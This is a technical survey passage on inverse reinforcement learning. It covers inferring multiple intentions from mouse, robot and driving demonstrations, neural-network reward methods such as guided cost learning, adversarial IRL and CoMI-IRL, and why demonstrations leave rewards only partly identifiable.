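If a driver changes lane in three-quarters of the responsibility-weighted observations and stays in lane in the rest, the Q-values of the two actions differ by $\ln 3$, as before. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value then gives the rewards. But this calculation can produce rewards for any policy that gives every action a positive probability. A good fit therefore shows that the expert alternates between patterns of action, but it cannot show that those patterns serve goals.

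The main data came from ten thirsty mice exploring a maze of 127 nodes in the dark for seven hours. Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps. With three intentions, PRISM had an average test log likelihood of $-0.65$ per step, compared with $-0.73$ for SWIRL and $-0.87$ for PRISM with one intention. The three intentions looked like seeking water, returning to the entrance and exploring, which agrees with the earlier models' results on the same data.

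The comparison with SWIRL may be unfair. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse is taking. If Sheng and colleagues compute the test score from the same network weights, PRISM receives each action as input before assigning it a probability. Suppose a driver chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and there are two intentions, one giving probability 0.9 to the first action and the other giving probability 0.9 to the second. A network that receives the action as input can always select the matching intention and score $\log 0.9=-0.11$, but a prediction made without that input can't average better than $\log 0.5=-0.69$. A fair test would give the network only the current state and earlier events.

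Sheng and colleagues also tested PRISM on a grid where a hidden counter rises each time the agent meets a barrier, which makes the agent more likely to give up and go home. PRISM's responsibilities followed the counter, but the reward results are mixed. For the "abandon" intention, the average value error was 5.60 for PRISM and 6.74 for a single reward. For the "goal" intention, it was 2.40 for PRISM and 2.06 for the single reward, although Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM did best on both.

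The third dataset, BridgeData V2, contains recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. Sheng and colleagues grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, the segments looked like recognizable phases of the task: approaching or leaving an object, gripping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. But all four could serve the single goal of moving the object.

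### Testing whether another goal is real

Besides using BIC, researchers can check whether an extra intention raises the likelihood of held-out trajectories. The table gives PRISM's test scores for different numbers of intentions.

| Intentions | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
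| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

The scores keep improving as intentions are added, so they can't be used alone to choose the number of intentions. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice partly because the maze has two obvious events, drinking and returning home, and partly to match earlier work. They chose four for the robot because adding more produced very short segments that were hard to interpret. Holding out whole animals or operators would be a stricter test than holding out segments, since segments from the same mouse reflect the same habits.

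Even a sound held-out test can favour a model with two goals when the driver has only one and sometimes acts at random. Suppose the driver is distracted at one decision in ten and then picks between two actions at random. At a decision where the fitted Boltzmann policy gives the wrong action a probability of 0.001, this driver takes it about 5 per cent of the time. Adding a second "intention" with a reward of zero everywhere, active a tenth of the time, improves the expected log likelihood by about 0.15 per decision, on both old and new data. After 100 such decisions the gain is 15, well above the BIC threshold of about 5 in the earlier highway example. Shrinking the weights of the single reward would raise the predicted rate of mistakes at these decisions but make it too high at others. A fairer test would compare the two-intention model with a one-goal model that includes occasional random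 actions.

A reward class that is too simple causes a similar error. The driver who speeds except near police has one nonlinear reward. A switching model with linear rewards can describe the same driver as hurried on most of the road and cautious near police, and it will predict new trips well. If the apparent goal depends only on the current state, the researcher should first try a single nonlinear reward.

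Different behaviour in the same state is better evidence of a second goal, but the state may omit something important. In the mouse maze, water was available at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that only wanted water would also have reason to leave after drinking and come back later. Adding the time since the last drink to the state would show how much of the switching a single reward can explain.

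Simulations can measure how often a method finds goals that aren't there. A researcher can generate many datasets from the best one-goal model, including its lapses, and fit both one and two goals to each. If adding a second goal improves the fit as much in 30 out of 100 simulated datasets as it does in the real data, the improvement is weak evidence for a second goal. Simulating data from two known goals shows how often the method would detect a real second goal with the same amount of data.

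Known labels are another check if they describe goals. Player names in the Mario game are useful because each player had a distinct style, but one person can have several goals and two people can share one. Researchers can also change an animal's needs directly. If mice drink before entering the maze, an intention that really is water-seeking should become less common, while the other intentions should keep roughly the same rewards.

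## Neural-network rewards, 2015 to 2026

Many methods that sort demonstrations by goal use linear rewards, so they can split demonstrations of one nonlinear reward into two goals. A neural network can represent a nonlinear reward without anyone choosing the right feature combinations beforehand. Researchers began training such networks by maximum likelihood in 2015, and later extended the approach to robots with unknown physics and to several experts.

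### A network in place of the weighted sum

A network computes the reward in layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative, and the reward is a weighted sum of the last units' outputs. Take the driver who speeds except near police, and let $f$ and $p$ be 1 when the car is fast and when police are nearby. The hidden unit $u = \max(0, f+p-1)$ equals 1 only when both are true. If a second unit simply copies $f$, the reward

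$$r = wf + vu \qquad\text{with } w = 1,\ v = -2$$

is 1 for speeding on an empty road, $-1$ for speeding near police and 0 for driving slowly. The unit $u$ does the work of a hand-made third feature, but training can find the weights inside it.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train the network with the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_s \big(\hat\mu(s) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial\theta},$$

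where $\hat\mu(s)$ is the average number of visits to state $s$ in a demonstration and $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the number expected under the current reward. With a linear reward, the last factor is the feature vector, and the formula reduces to demonstrated minus expected features, as in linear maximum entropy IRL.

In each round, the network computes every state's reward, and the same backward and forward passes as in the linear method give the expected visits. Backpropagation, the chain rule applied layer by layer, then turns the differences between demonstrated and expected visits into weight changes. A small penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

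Suppose that, early in training, the model speeds near police 0.5 more times per trip than the driver, and speeds on empty roads 0.4 fewer times. The gradient for $w$ is $0.4-0.5=-0.1$, because the two errors nearly cancel. A linear reward can adjust only this weight for speed. The gradient for $v$ is $-0.5$, since $u$ is active only near police, so the network can correct the error near police without worsening the one on empty roads.

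Modular IRL also computes one derivative per state, but it adds these derivatives to the current rewards and trains a separate regression model on the results. If that model is a neural network that starts from its previous weights, its initial errors equal the changes modular IRL has just made to the rewards, so its first training step is the same as backpropagating the derivatives. Deep maximum entropy IRL takes one such step and then recomputes the visits, whereas modular IRL keeps training until the network fits the targets, which can make its update differ from the likelihood gradient. Unlike deep maximum entropy IRL, modular IRL can also use decision trees.

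### Against Gaussian processes

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared a two-hidden-layer neural network to Gaussian process IRL (GPIRL) on the 32-by-32 objectworld, using demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations. The network needed more, but with enough of them it lost about as little true reward as GPIRL, on the training grids and on new ones. The network overfitted slightly more as the researchers added irrelevant colours.

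The network did better on a second benchmark, the *binaryworld*, where every cell is red or blue. The nine features give the colours of a cell and its eight neighbours. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell can therefore change the reward from positive to negative, whereas GPIRL's kernel favours similar rewards for patterns that differ in one cell. With 128 demonstrations, GPIRL's reward map was too smooth and was wrong for patterns missing from the demonstrations, while the network's map was accurate. Choi and Kim's method, which combines features with AND and NOT, also did badly, because it would need a separate combination for each of the $2^9 = 512$ patterns. Wulfmeier and colleagues designed this benchmark, and it suits a network because the reward depends on a count and a network's units add up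 their inputs.

They also removed the hand-made spatial features. The network received only the objects in each cell, and its first two layers combined each cell with its neighbours. With enough demonstrations, it approached the performance of the version with the hand-made features. It could not have done better, because those features defined the true reward.

### Estimating the likelihood from samples

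Deep maximum entropy IRL, like GPIRL, has to solve the decision problem in every round. This cannot be done exactly for a robot arm that handles objects whose physics nobody has modelled. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) instead estimate the quantities they need from trajectories the robot performs. They use costs, which are negative rewards.

The difficult part of the likelihood is $Z$, the sum of $e^{r(\xi)}$ over all possible trajectories. If a policy generates trajectory $\xi$ with probability $q(\xi)$, then $M$ samples from it give the estimate

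$$\hat Z = \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \frac{e^{r(\xi_j)}}{q(\xi_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. If only two trajectories are possible, with rewards $\ln 3$ and 0, then $Z = 3+1 = 4$. A policy that picks the better one with probability 0.75 gives an estimate of $3/0.75 = 4$ or $1/0.25 = 4$, so one sample is enough. If the policy picks the better one with probability 0.01, ten samples miss it 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then $1/0.99 \approx 1.01$.

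The best sampling policy is therefore one that behaves well under the current reward. Guided cost learning alternates between improving the robot's controller under the current reward and updating the reward with all the samples collected so far. Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the samples when they trained on small batches. Otherwise the reward of the demonstrated trajectories could rise without limit, since no sample resembled them.

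Two extra penalties supply some of the structure that hand-made features would provide. One discourages abrupt changes in how fast the reward rises or falls along a trajectory. The other discourages sharp drops in reward during a demonstration, which suits tasks that progress towards a goal.

Finn and colleagues guided a real robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations each of placing a dish in a rack and pouring almonds into a cup. When they wrote a cost function for the dish task by hand, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. The table gives success rates. Unlike guided cost learning, relative entropy IRL keeps its sampling policy fixed.

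| Task and form of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained along with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler reward | 0% | 0% | – |

The simpler reward was quadratic in the robot's measurements, so it was linear in their squares and products. Its failure is good evidence that pouring needed a more flexible reward. But the drop from 84.7 to 34 per cent weakens the argument that learned rewards transfer. The robot succeeded at new cup positions mainly when it kept learning the reward there. Finn and colleagues concluded that, for complex movements, the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

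### A classifier that contains the reward

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, alternates between two steps. It trains a classifier, called a *discriminator*, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, then uses reinforcement learning to make the learner's behaviour harder to distinguish from the expert's. The method needs samples from the environment but no transition model.

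Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, show how such a classifier relates to maximum likelihood. Let $q(s,a)$ be the share of the learner's time spent on each state and action. The classifier's probability that a pair came from the expert is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}/\omega}{e^{r(s,a)}/\omega + q(s,a)},$$

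where $\omega$ is a learned number that takes the place of $Z$. The ideal classifier has the expert's true share in place of $e^{r}/\omega$. Training the classifier therefore fits $e^r/\omega$ to the expert's behaviour, which is also what maximum likelihood does. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that the two have the same solution when $\omega$ has its best value.

Their proof replaces the expert's distribution with the model's estimate of it, so the likelihood and classifier gradients agree exactly only when the fit is good. In the lane-change example, if the expert changes lane three times in four, the learner acts at random and the weight starts at zero, the likelihood gradient per decision is $0.75-0.5=0.25$, while the classifier's is 0.125. Both gradients reach zero at $\theta=\ln 3$.

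In this version, the likelihood treats the reward as the logarithm of how often the expert does something, up to a constant. So a road that the expert uses only to reach the shop gets a high reward of its own. In MLIRL the road doesn't need one, because the Q-values account for where it leads.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method by Ho and Ermon, uses an ordinary classifier with no separate reward inside it. The learner receives $-\log(1-D)$ as its reward. If training succeeds completely, $D$ is 1/2 for everything the expert does, and the learner's reward is $\ln 2$ everywhere it goes. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so perfect imitation can leave GAIL with no useful reward. By contrast, $D=1/2$ in the formula above implies $r = \log q + \log\omega$, which still varies with the behaviour.

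### One network for several experts

*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combines deep maximum entropy IRL with clustering. A shared five-layer network learns new features from the original ones, and each intention has its own linear reward over them. Every trajectory helps train the shared network, so an intention with few demonstrations still benefits from demonstrations of the others.

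The method infers the number of intentions using Choi and Kim's prior, and each new intention starts with random weights. One version of the algorithm computes each intention's responsibility for a trajectory, including that of a new intention, and samples the trajectory's assignment from these responsibilities. The other version uses Choi and Kim's accept-or-reject step. Both then update the network using the gap in visits. The first version takes longer per round but converges sooner.

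The researchers extended objectworld and binaryworld so that, for example, the same cell is worth 5 to one expert and $-10$ to another. Both versions of the new method lost less true reward than EM with MLIRL and Choi and Kim's method, especially on these two benchmarks. Both older methods had linear rewards and could not have represented the true ones, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of nonlinear rewards from the effect of the new clustering. The new method also lost less on a grid with linear rewards, which is better evidence for its way of clustering. Fixing the number of intentions at two or five increased the loss when the true number was different. All of these methods still required known transitions.

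### Latent codes and shared roads

Another family of methods extends GAIL to several experts without known transitions. InfoGAIL and IntentionGAIL, two equivalent methods from 2017, give the policy a *latent code*, a number $i$ that the policy should come to treat as an intention. A second network $P(i\mid s,a)$ tries to guess the code from what the policy does, and the policy's reward is

$$-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)+\lambda\log P(i\mid s,a).$$

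The second term encourages the policy to behave differently for each code, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Bighashdel and colleagues showed in 2022 that this term penalizes correct behaviour when the experts' behaviour overlaps. Suppose drivers with three destinations all start on the same road, where the best guess gives each code a probability of 1/3. With $\lambda=1$, perfect imitation on that road gets a reward of $\ln 2-\ln 3=-0.41$, compared with 0.69 after the routes separate. The policy can reduce the penalty by using a different lane for each destination, even if no expert did so.

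Their own method, *EM-GAIL*, trains the discriminator to evaluate each intention separately and drops the second term. A perfect imitation then has a reward of 0.69 on every road. The researcher has to supply the number of intentions.

They tested it on simulated robots and measured how many of the experts' recorded state-action pairs each method assigned to the right intention. With two directions of movement for a hopping robot, EM-GAIL scored 99.2 per cent and InfoGAIL 99.3. With four targets for a robot arm, EM-GAIL scored 96.8 and InfoGAIL 52.4. The theorem about shared pairs may not explain this large advantage. No method can correctly assign more than half of the pairs that two intentions share equally, so a score of 96.8 per cent means that at most about 6 per cent of the arm's recorded pairs were shared in this way. Bighashdel and colleagues had measured overlap by how badly a mixture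 of bell curves separated the intentions, but such a mixture can also separate distinct groups badly if they have complicated shapes.

*Ess-InfoGAIL*, a latent-code method from 2023, also uses a few labelled demonstrations and fixes the number of codes in advance.

### Clustering behaviour before fitting rewards

Mone and colleagues object that latent-code methods learn the groups and the rewards together, so an error in one spreads to the other and is hard to trace. Their 2026 method, *CoMI-IRL*, separates the two tasks.

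A transformer first converts each trajectory into a list of 32 numbers. In *contrastive* training, the network processes each trajectory twice, with different units randomly switched off, and learns to make the two lists similar to each other and different from those of other trajectories. It also learns to give short segments lists similar to that of the trajectory they came from.

The second stage links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the links form disconnected groups, those groups are the clusters. Otherwise, an algorithm searches for densely linked groups and keeps the grouping that changes least as the algorithm's settings vary. The researcher need not specify the number of clusters. Finally, GAIL or adversarial IRL fits a reward to each cluster.

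Mone and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations from each of three or six trained policies. They ran Ess-InfoGAIL with 3, 6 and 12 codes. The table shows how well the groups matched the true policies, measured by normalized mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated groups. The last column shows the results of applying the same kind of graph clustering to the original trajectories, without the transformer.

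| Robot (true number of modes) | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 codes | 6 codes | 12 codes | Graph clustering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm (6) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Pusher, an arm (6) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Half-cheetah (3) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

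CoMI-IRL did at least as well as Ess-InfoGAIL in every test, even when Ess-InfoGAIL was given the right number of codes and had labels for 1 per cent of the demonstrations. Some of the low scores with the wrong number of codes are unavoidable. With three groups for six equally common modes, no method can score above 0.76, and Ess-InfoGAIL reached 0.74 on the pusher. The transformer helped most on the reacher and the walker, where the original trajectories were hard to separate.

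On the reacher task, CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters for six modes, because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. Splitting each mode evenly in two gives the reported score of 0.84. Mone and colleagues count the split as a discovery, since it lets a user choose the elbow position.

The results for rewards are less clear. The next table gives the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards. This distance runs from 0 (best) to 1 and ignores certain differences between rewards that do not affect behaviour. Ess-InfoGAIL is given the true number of codes.

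| Robot | Ess-InfoGAIL | CoMI-IRL with GAIL | CoMI-IRL with adversarial IRL | Graph clustering only, with adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Pusher | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Walker | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Since Ess-InfoGAIL is built on GAIL, the fairest comparison is with the GAIL version of CoMI-IRL. That version's rewards were closer to the true reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's on three robots, slightly further on the hopper and clearly further on the reacher. Graph clustering without the transformer did nearly as well as CoMI-IRL when both used adversarial IRL. On the hopper, both methods produced the same perfect clusters, so the gap between distances of 0.56 and 0.63 must come from chance in the reward learning. Fitting rewards separately seems to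 help, but these distances are little evidence that the transformer improves the rewards further.

On the reacher, each of CoMI-IRL's rewards also penalizes the other elbow position, although the true reward does not depend on elbow position. Taking the larger of the two rewards for each target reduced the distance to 0.54, lower than any version of Ess-InfoGAIL. But this requires knowing which clusters share a target, which the method does not determine.

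The learned policies are stronger evidence for CoMI-IRL. On the reacher, they outperformed Ess-InfoGAIL's policies by 2.4 to 4.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. Mone and colleagues report advantages of 1.07 to 4.65 standard deviations for all the robots in their main text, but on the walker their appendix lists only 0.39 to 0.64 with adversarial IRL and no significant advantage with GAIL.

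The reported running times for the two methods are similar, but they include reward learning for only one cluster, on the assumption that all the clusters train in parallel. Training the reacher's 12 clusters one after another would take about three hours, compared with 41 minutes for Ess-InfoGAIL with six codes.

### When behaviour and goals come apart

Clustering by behaviour works well in these tests partly because each trained policy had its own goal and moved in its own way. In other settings, one goal can produce different behaviour. If a driver swerves onto the verge only when a car blocks the way, behavioural clustering may put the clear and blocked trips in separate groups. Each reward is then fitted to fewer trips, and the reward for the clear trips is fitted without any evidence about the verge. Reward-based clustering can keep the trips together because one pair of weights explains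 both.

The opposite error occurs when drivers with different goals mostly behave alike. Suppose two drivers act identically for 57 of 60 steps, but at the other three, all dangerous moments, the first takes the verge with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. A trajectory with three swerves is $9^3=729$ times as probable under the first driver's reward as under the second's, so EM separates the drivers easily. Their trajectories may look nearly the same under a measure of overall similarity, since 95 per cent of the steps match.

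Reward-based clustering can converge on the wrong groups, as EM did in some of the earlier tests. Its advantage also depends on the reward model being able to represent the same goal in different circumstances, and an expressive network trained on little data may fail to do this. Behavioural clustering lets a researcher inspect the groups before fitting any rewards. Snoswell and colleagues' approach for linear rewards is a reasonable compromise, because it starts from behavioural clusters but lets EM reassign trajectories. CoMI-IRL, by contrast, fixes the clusters before reward learning begins.

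### What hand-made features provided

When a reward is linear in hand-made features, a researcher can read the preferences from the weights, such as $-10$ for a collision and $-1$ for driving on the verge. A neural network spreads the same preferences over many weights, none of which has a clear meaning alone. The researcher has to vary its inputs and see how the reward changes to find out what the network has learned.

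Features also reduce the amount of data needed, because they rule out most possible rewards in advance. Wulfmeier and colleagues' network needed more demonstrations when it had to learn its own spatial features. Finn and colleagues tried to learn a reward directly from camera pixels and failed because too many rewards fitted the demonstrations.

A flexible network can be a disadvantage even when it receives good features. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled visitors walking among 13 exhibits in a Los Angeles museum. The features were the distances to the exhibits and the visitor's position. Their reward is

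$$r(s)=-\tfrac12\,d\big(\phi(s),\theta\big)^2,$$

where $d$ is a distance in curved, "hyperbolic" space. The reward is highest when the features equal $\theta$, so each of its 15 parameters is the preferred value of one feature. The deep network had 1,601 parameters. After training on 18 walks, the best hyperbolic version predicted new walks more accurately than the network, though the test set contained only four.

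Rusu and colleagues then varied two exhibit distances at a time and looked for interactions, meaning effects that the distances did not have separately. Only the hyperbolic rewards showed any. The network could have represented interactions, but apparently did not learn them from so few walks. Almost any reward fitted with the hyperbolic formula will have interactions, so the result doesn't show that visitors value combinations of exhibits.

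## What demonstrations cannot determine, 2016 to 2026

Recording more museum visitors would have reduced the chance errors in the fitted rewards. Some uncertainty would have remained even with unlimited data, because many different rewards lead to the same policy.

### All the rewards behind one policy

Suppose an observer knows the expert's action probabilities in every state, the transitions, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Suppose also that the expert follows the policy from maximum causal entropy IRL, $\pi(s,a) = e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where $V$ is the soft maximum of the Q-values. Taking logarithms and substituting $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V(s')$ gives

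$$r(s,a) = \frac1\beta\log\pi(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right except $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that *every* function $V$ gives a valid reward. To check this, choose any $V$, define $r$ by the formula, and compute the soft maximum that results:

$$\frac1\beta\log\sum_a e^{\beta\left(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')V(s')\right)} = \frac1\beta\log\sum_a\pi(s,a)\,e^{\beta V(s)} = V(s).$$

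The chosen $V$ therefore satisfies the equations for the value function. These have only one solution when $\gamma<1$, so an expert with reward $r$ follows exactly the policy $\pi$.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves $n$ degrees of freedom in the rewards, one per state.

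For example, suppose a road has a slow lane and a fast lane, and at each step the driver either stays in lane or changes. Let $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. From either lane, the driver chooses the fast lane three times in four. Each row of the table gives a reward that produces this behaviour. The last column gives the predicted probability that the driver moves to the fast lane if the trip instead ends after one more action.

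| Reward | Slow lane: change | Slow lane: stay | Fast lane: stay | Fast lane: change | Moves to the fast lane at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lanes have the same value | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.29 | −1.39 | 75% |
| Reward depends only on the lane | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 50% |
| Fast lane has a value 3 higher | −2.99 | −1.39 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 17% |
| Staying is worth 0 in both lanes | 10.99 | 0 | 0 | −10.99 | over 99.9% |

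Any row is enough to copy this driver on the original road, but when the road changes, their predictions range from 17 per cent to near certainty. The last row follows a common rule in economics, which fixes the reward of one action at zero in every state. The rule picks out a single reward, but here that reward implies that the driver gets enormous pleasure from entering the fast lane and equal pain from leaving it.

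Any two rewards in the set differ by a term of the form $W(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')W(s')$, known as *potential shaping*. It adds $W(s)$ to the driver's reward in each state and subtracts the discounted average of $W$ over the next states. Over a whole trajectory, these terms cancel on average except for $W$ of the starting state, so every policy gains the same total. But $r(s,a)$ contains the average computed under the *old* transitions. If an action now leads somewhere else, the terms no longer cancel.

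MLIRL uses the Boltzmann average instead of the soft maximum, but this leaves the same freedom. The policy determines each state's Q-values up to a constant. If $H(s)$ is the entropy of the policy in state $s$, substituting $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(s,a)Q(s,a)$ gives

$$r(s,a) = \frac1\beta\big[\log\pi(s,a)+H(s)\big] + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s'),$$

again with one free number per state. In the two-lane example both states have the same entropy, so every reward in the table simply rises by 0.56. One difference is that the Boltzmann average can have several solutions for the same reward, so MLIRL's recursion could settle on a policy other than $\pi$.

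Several recent papers propose rules for choosing one reward from the set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how accurately data can recover a reward chosen by least squares. Even when the estimate is accurate, the chosen reward can match the expert's only if the expert's reward fits the rule.

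### How features shrink the set

Building the reward from a few features removes most of this freedom, because demonstrations cannot distinguish two rewards only if the shaping term between them is also a combination of those features. If the reward in the two-lane example has one weight for being in the fast lane and another for changing lane in either direction, the driver's behaviour determines both weights.

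Giving separate weights to entering and leaving the fast lane adds one feature and makes the reward ambiguous again, although it is still linear. Adding 0.1 to the weight on the fast lane, subtracting 0.9 from the weight on entering it and adding 0.9 to the weight on leaving it does not change the driver's behaviour. A neural network that can assign any reward to any state and action restores all the ambiguity.

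A nonlinear reward need not be so flexible. In Vroman's ten-state problem, the agent chooses among four directions in one state and has no choice elsewhere, so a Boltzmann expert's behaviour gives three independent numbers. If each state has its own reward, there are ten unknowns and seven remain free. If the reward is any function of the two features, red and striped, there are four unknowns and only one remains free, a harmless constant added to the reward in every state. How much remains undetermined depends on how many states and actions can have different rewards, compared with how many choices the expert makes.

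*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that what an observer can learn about the weights also depends on the environment, specifically on how features differ between the trajectories it allows. For example, if every route to work passes exactly one toll booth, a driver's choice of route cannot reveal how much they dislike tolls.

A reward that depends only on the state can sometimes be recovered from one expert. Two states are linked if there is some state where one action can lead to the first and another action can lead to the second. Cao and colleagues prove that, when transitions are deterministic, the policy determines such a reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The two lanes are linked, so an observer who knows that the reward depends only on the lane can select the second row of the table.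 The observer cannot confirm that assumption from the behaviour alone, because the other rows fit it equally well.

A known end to the task can also help identify the reward. The last column of the table shows that observing the driver's final action once would distinguish the four rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this works more generally when the reward stays the same over time and the expert's actions can lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

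### Two drivers who share a reward

A more general remedy is to observe behavior driven by the same reward under different conditions. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who can choose the environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an additive constant. For soft-optimal experts, two environments are often enough.

Suppose two experts share a reward but have different transitions or discount factors. Writing the formula for $r(s,a)$ once for each expert and subtracting gives

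$$V_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s,a,s')V_1(s')-V_2(s)+\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s,a,s')V_2(s')=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(s,a)}{\pi_1(s,a)}.$$

There is one such linear equation for every state and action, and only $2n$ unknowns. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run before anyone collects data. Let $T_i^a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for expert $i$ under action $a$. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

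$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T_1^{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T_2^{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T_1^{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T_2^{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. It can never reach $2n$, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy.

Suppose a second, less patient driver uses the same two lanes with $\gamma_2=0.5$. The matrix has two rows for staying and two for changing:

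$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0.5&0\\0&0.1&0&0.5\\1&-0.9&1&-0.5\\-0.9&1&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, and this is the only linear dependence, so the rank is 3, as required. Under the four rewards in the table, the second driver would move to the fast lane 75, 65, 47 and 99.6 per cent of the time. If the observed figure is 65 per cent, the reward depends only on the lane.

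In practice, the two experts' discount factors must also differ enough. An error of 0.1 in the second driver's log odds shifts the estimated difference in value between the lanes by $0.1/(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)$, which is 0.25 here. If the second driver's discount factor were 0.85, the shift would be 2, even though the rank would still be 3.

Some rewards cannot be identified from demonstrations by any number of experts. For example, no action affects the weather, so a bonus for sunshine does not change an expert's decisions. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when the state includes a variable that actions cannot affect, even if that variable changes differently in different environments.

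However, a reward can transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from two experts works in a third environment if and only if observing an expert there would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. Demonstrations from four experts, each in a different wind, did not determine the reward, but any reward consistent with all four gave optimal behaviour under new wind patterns.

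They also modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed. Once they restricted the reward to three known features (sales, existing capital and investment), the two experts' behaviour determined all three weights exactly.

Experts with different rewards do not reduce the ambiguity in this way. Each new reward adds $nk$ unknowns but only $n(k-1)$ new numbers from which to infer them, so the ambiguity grows. Clustering can separate such experts into groups, but each group's reward remains just as ambiguous unless its members face different conditions. Treating experts with different rewards as if they shared one is worse, although the equations then often have no exact solution, which would alert the observer to the mistake.

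To reduce the number of demonstrations needed, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where to watch the expert. The learner first cycles through the available environments to roughly estimate a linear reward. It then calculates how sensitive the best policy in each environment is to the weights that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstrations in the environment with the greatest sensitivity. The guaranteed upper bound on the loss after $n$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

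### Learning from worse drivers

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019; written up by Castro in 2011) gives an example in which an expert always chooses the best of three options. Because the expert never chooses the other two, the demonstrations can't show whether they are about equally bad or one is much worse. A Boltzmann expert would eventually reveal the difference by choosing the much worse option less often, but only through rare mistakes.

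Their method takes demonstrators of different skill, already ranked, and looks for weights that separate the ranks by the widest margins. They tested it on a 16-by-16 grid where even rows are better than odd ones, though the optimal route does not show this. The method recovered the preference for even rows and earned at least 20 per cent more, relative to the optimum, than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. It also had more information, because it learned from three extra policies designed to show the difference between the rows.

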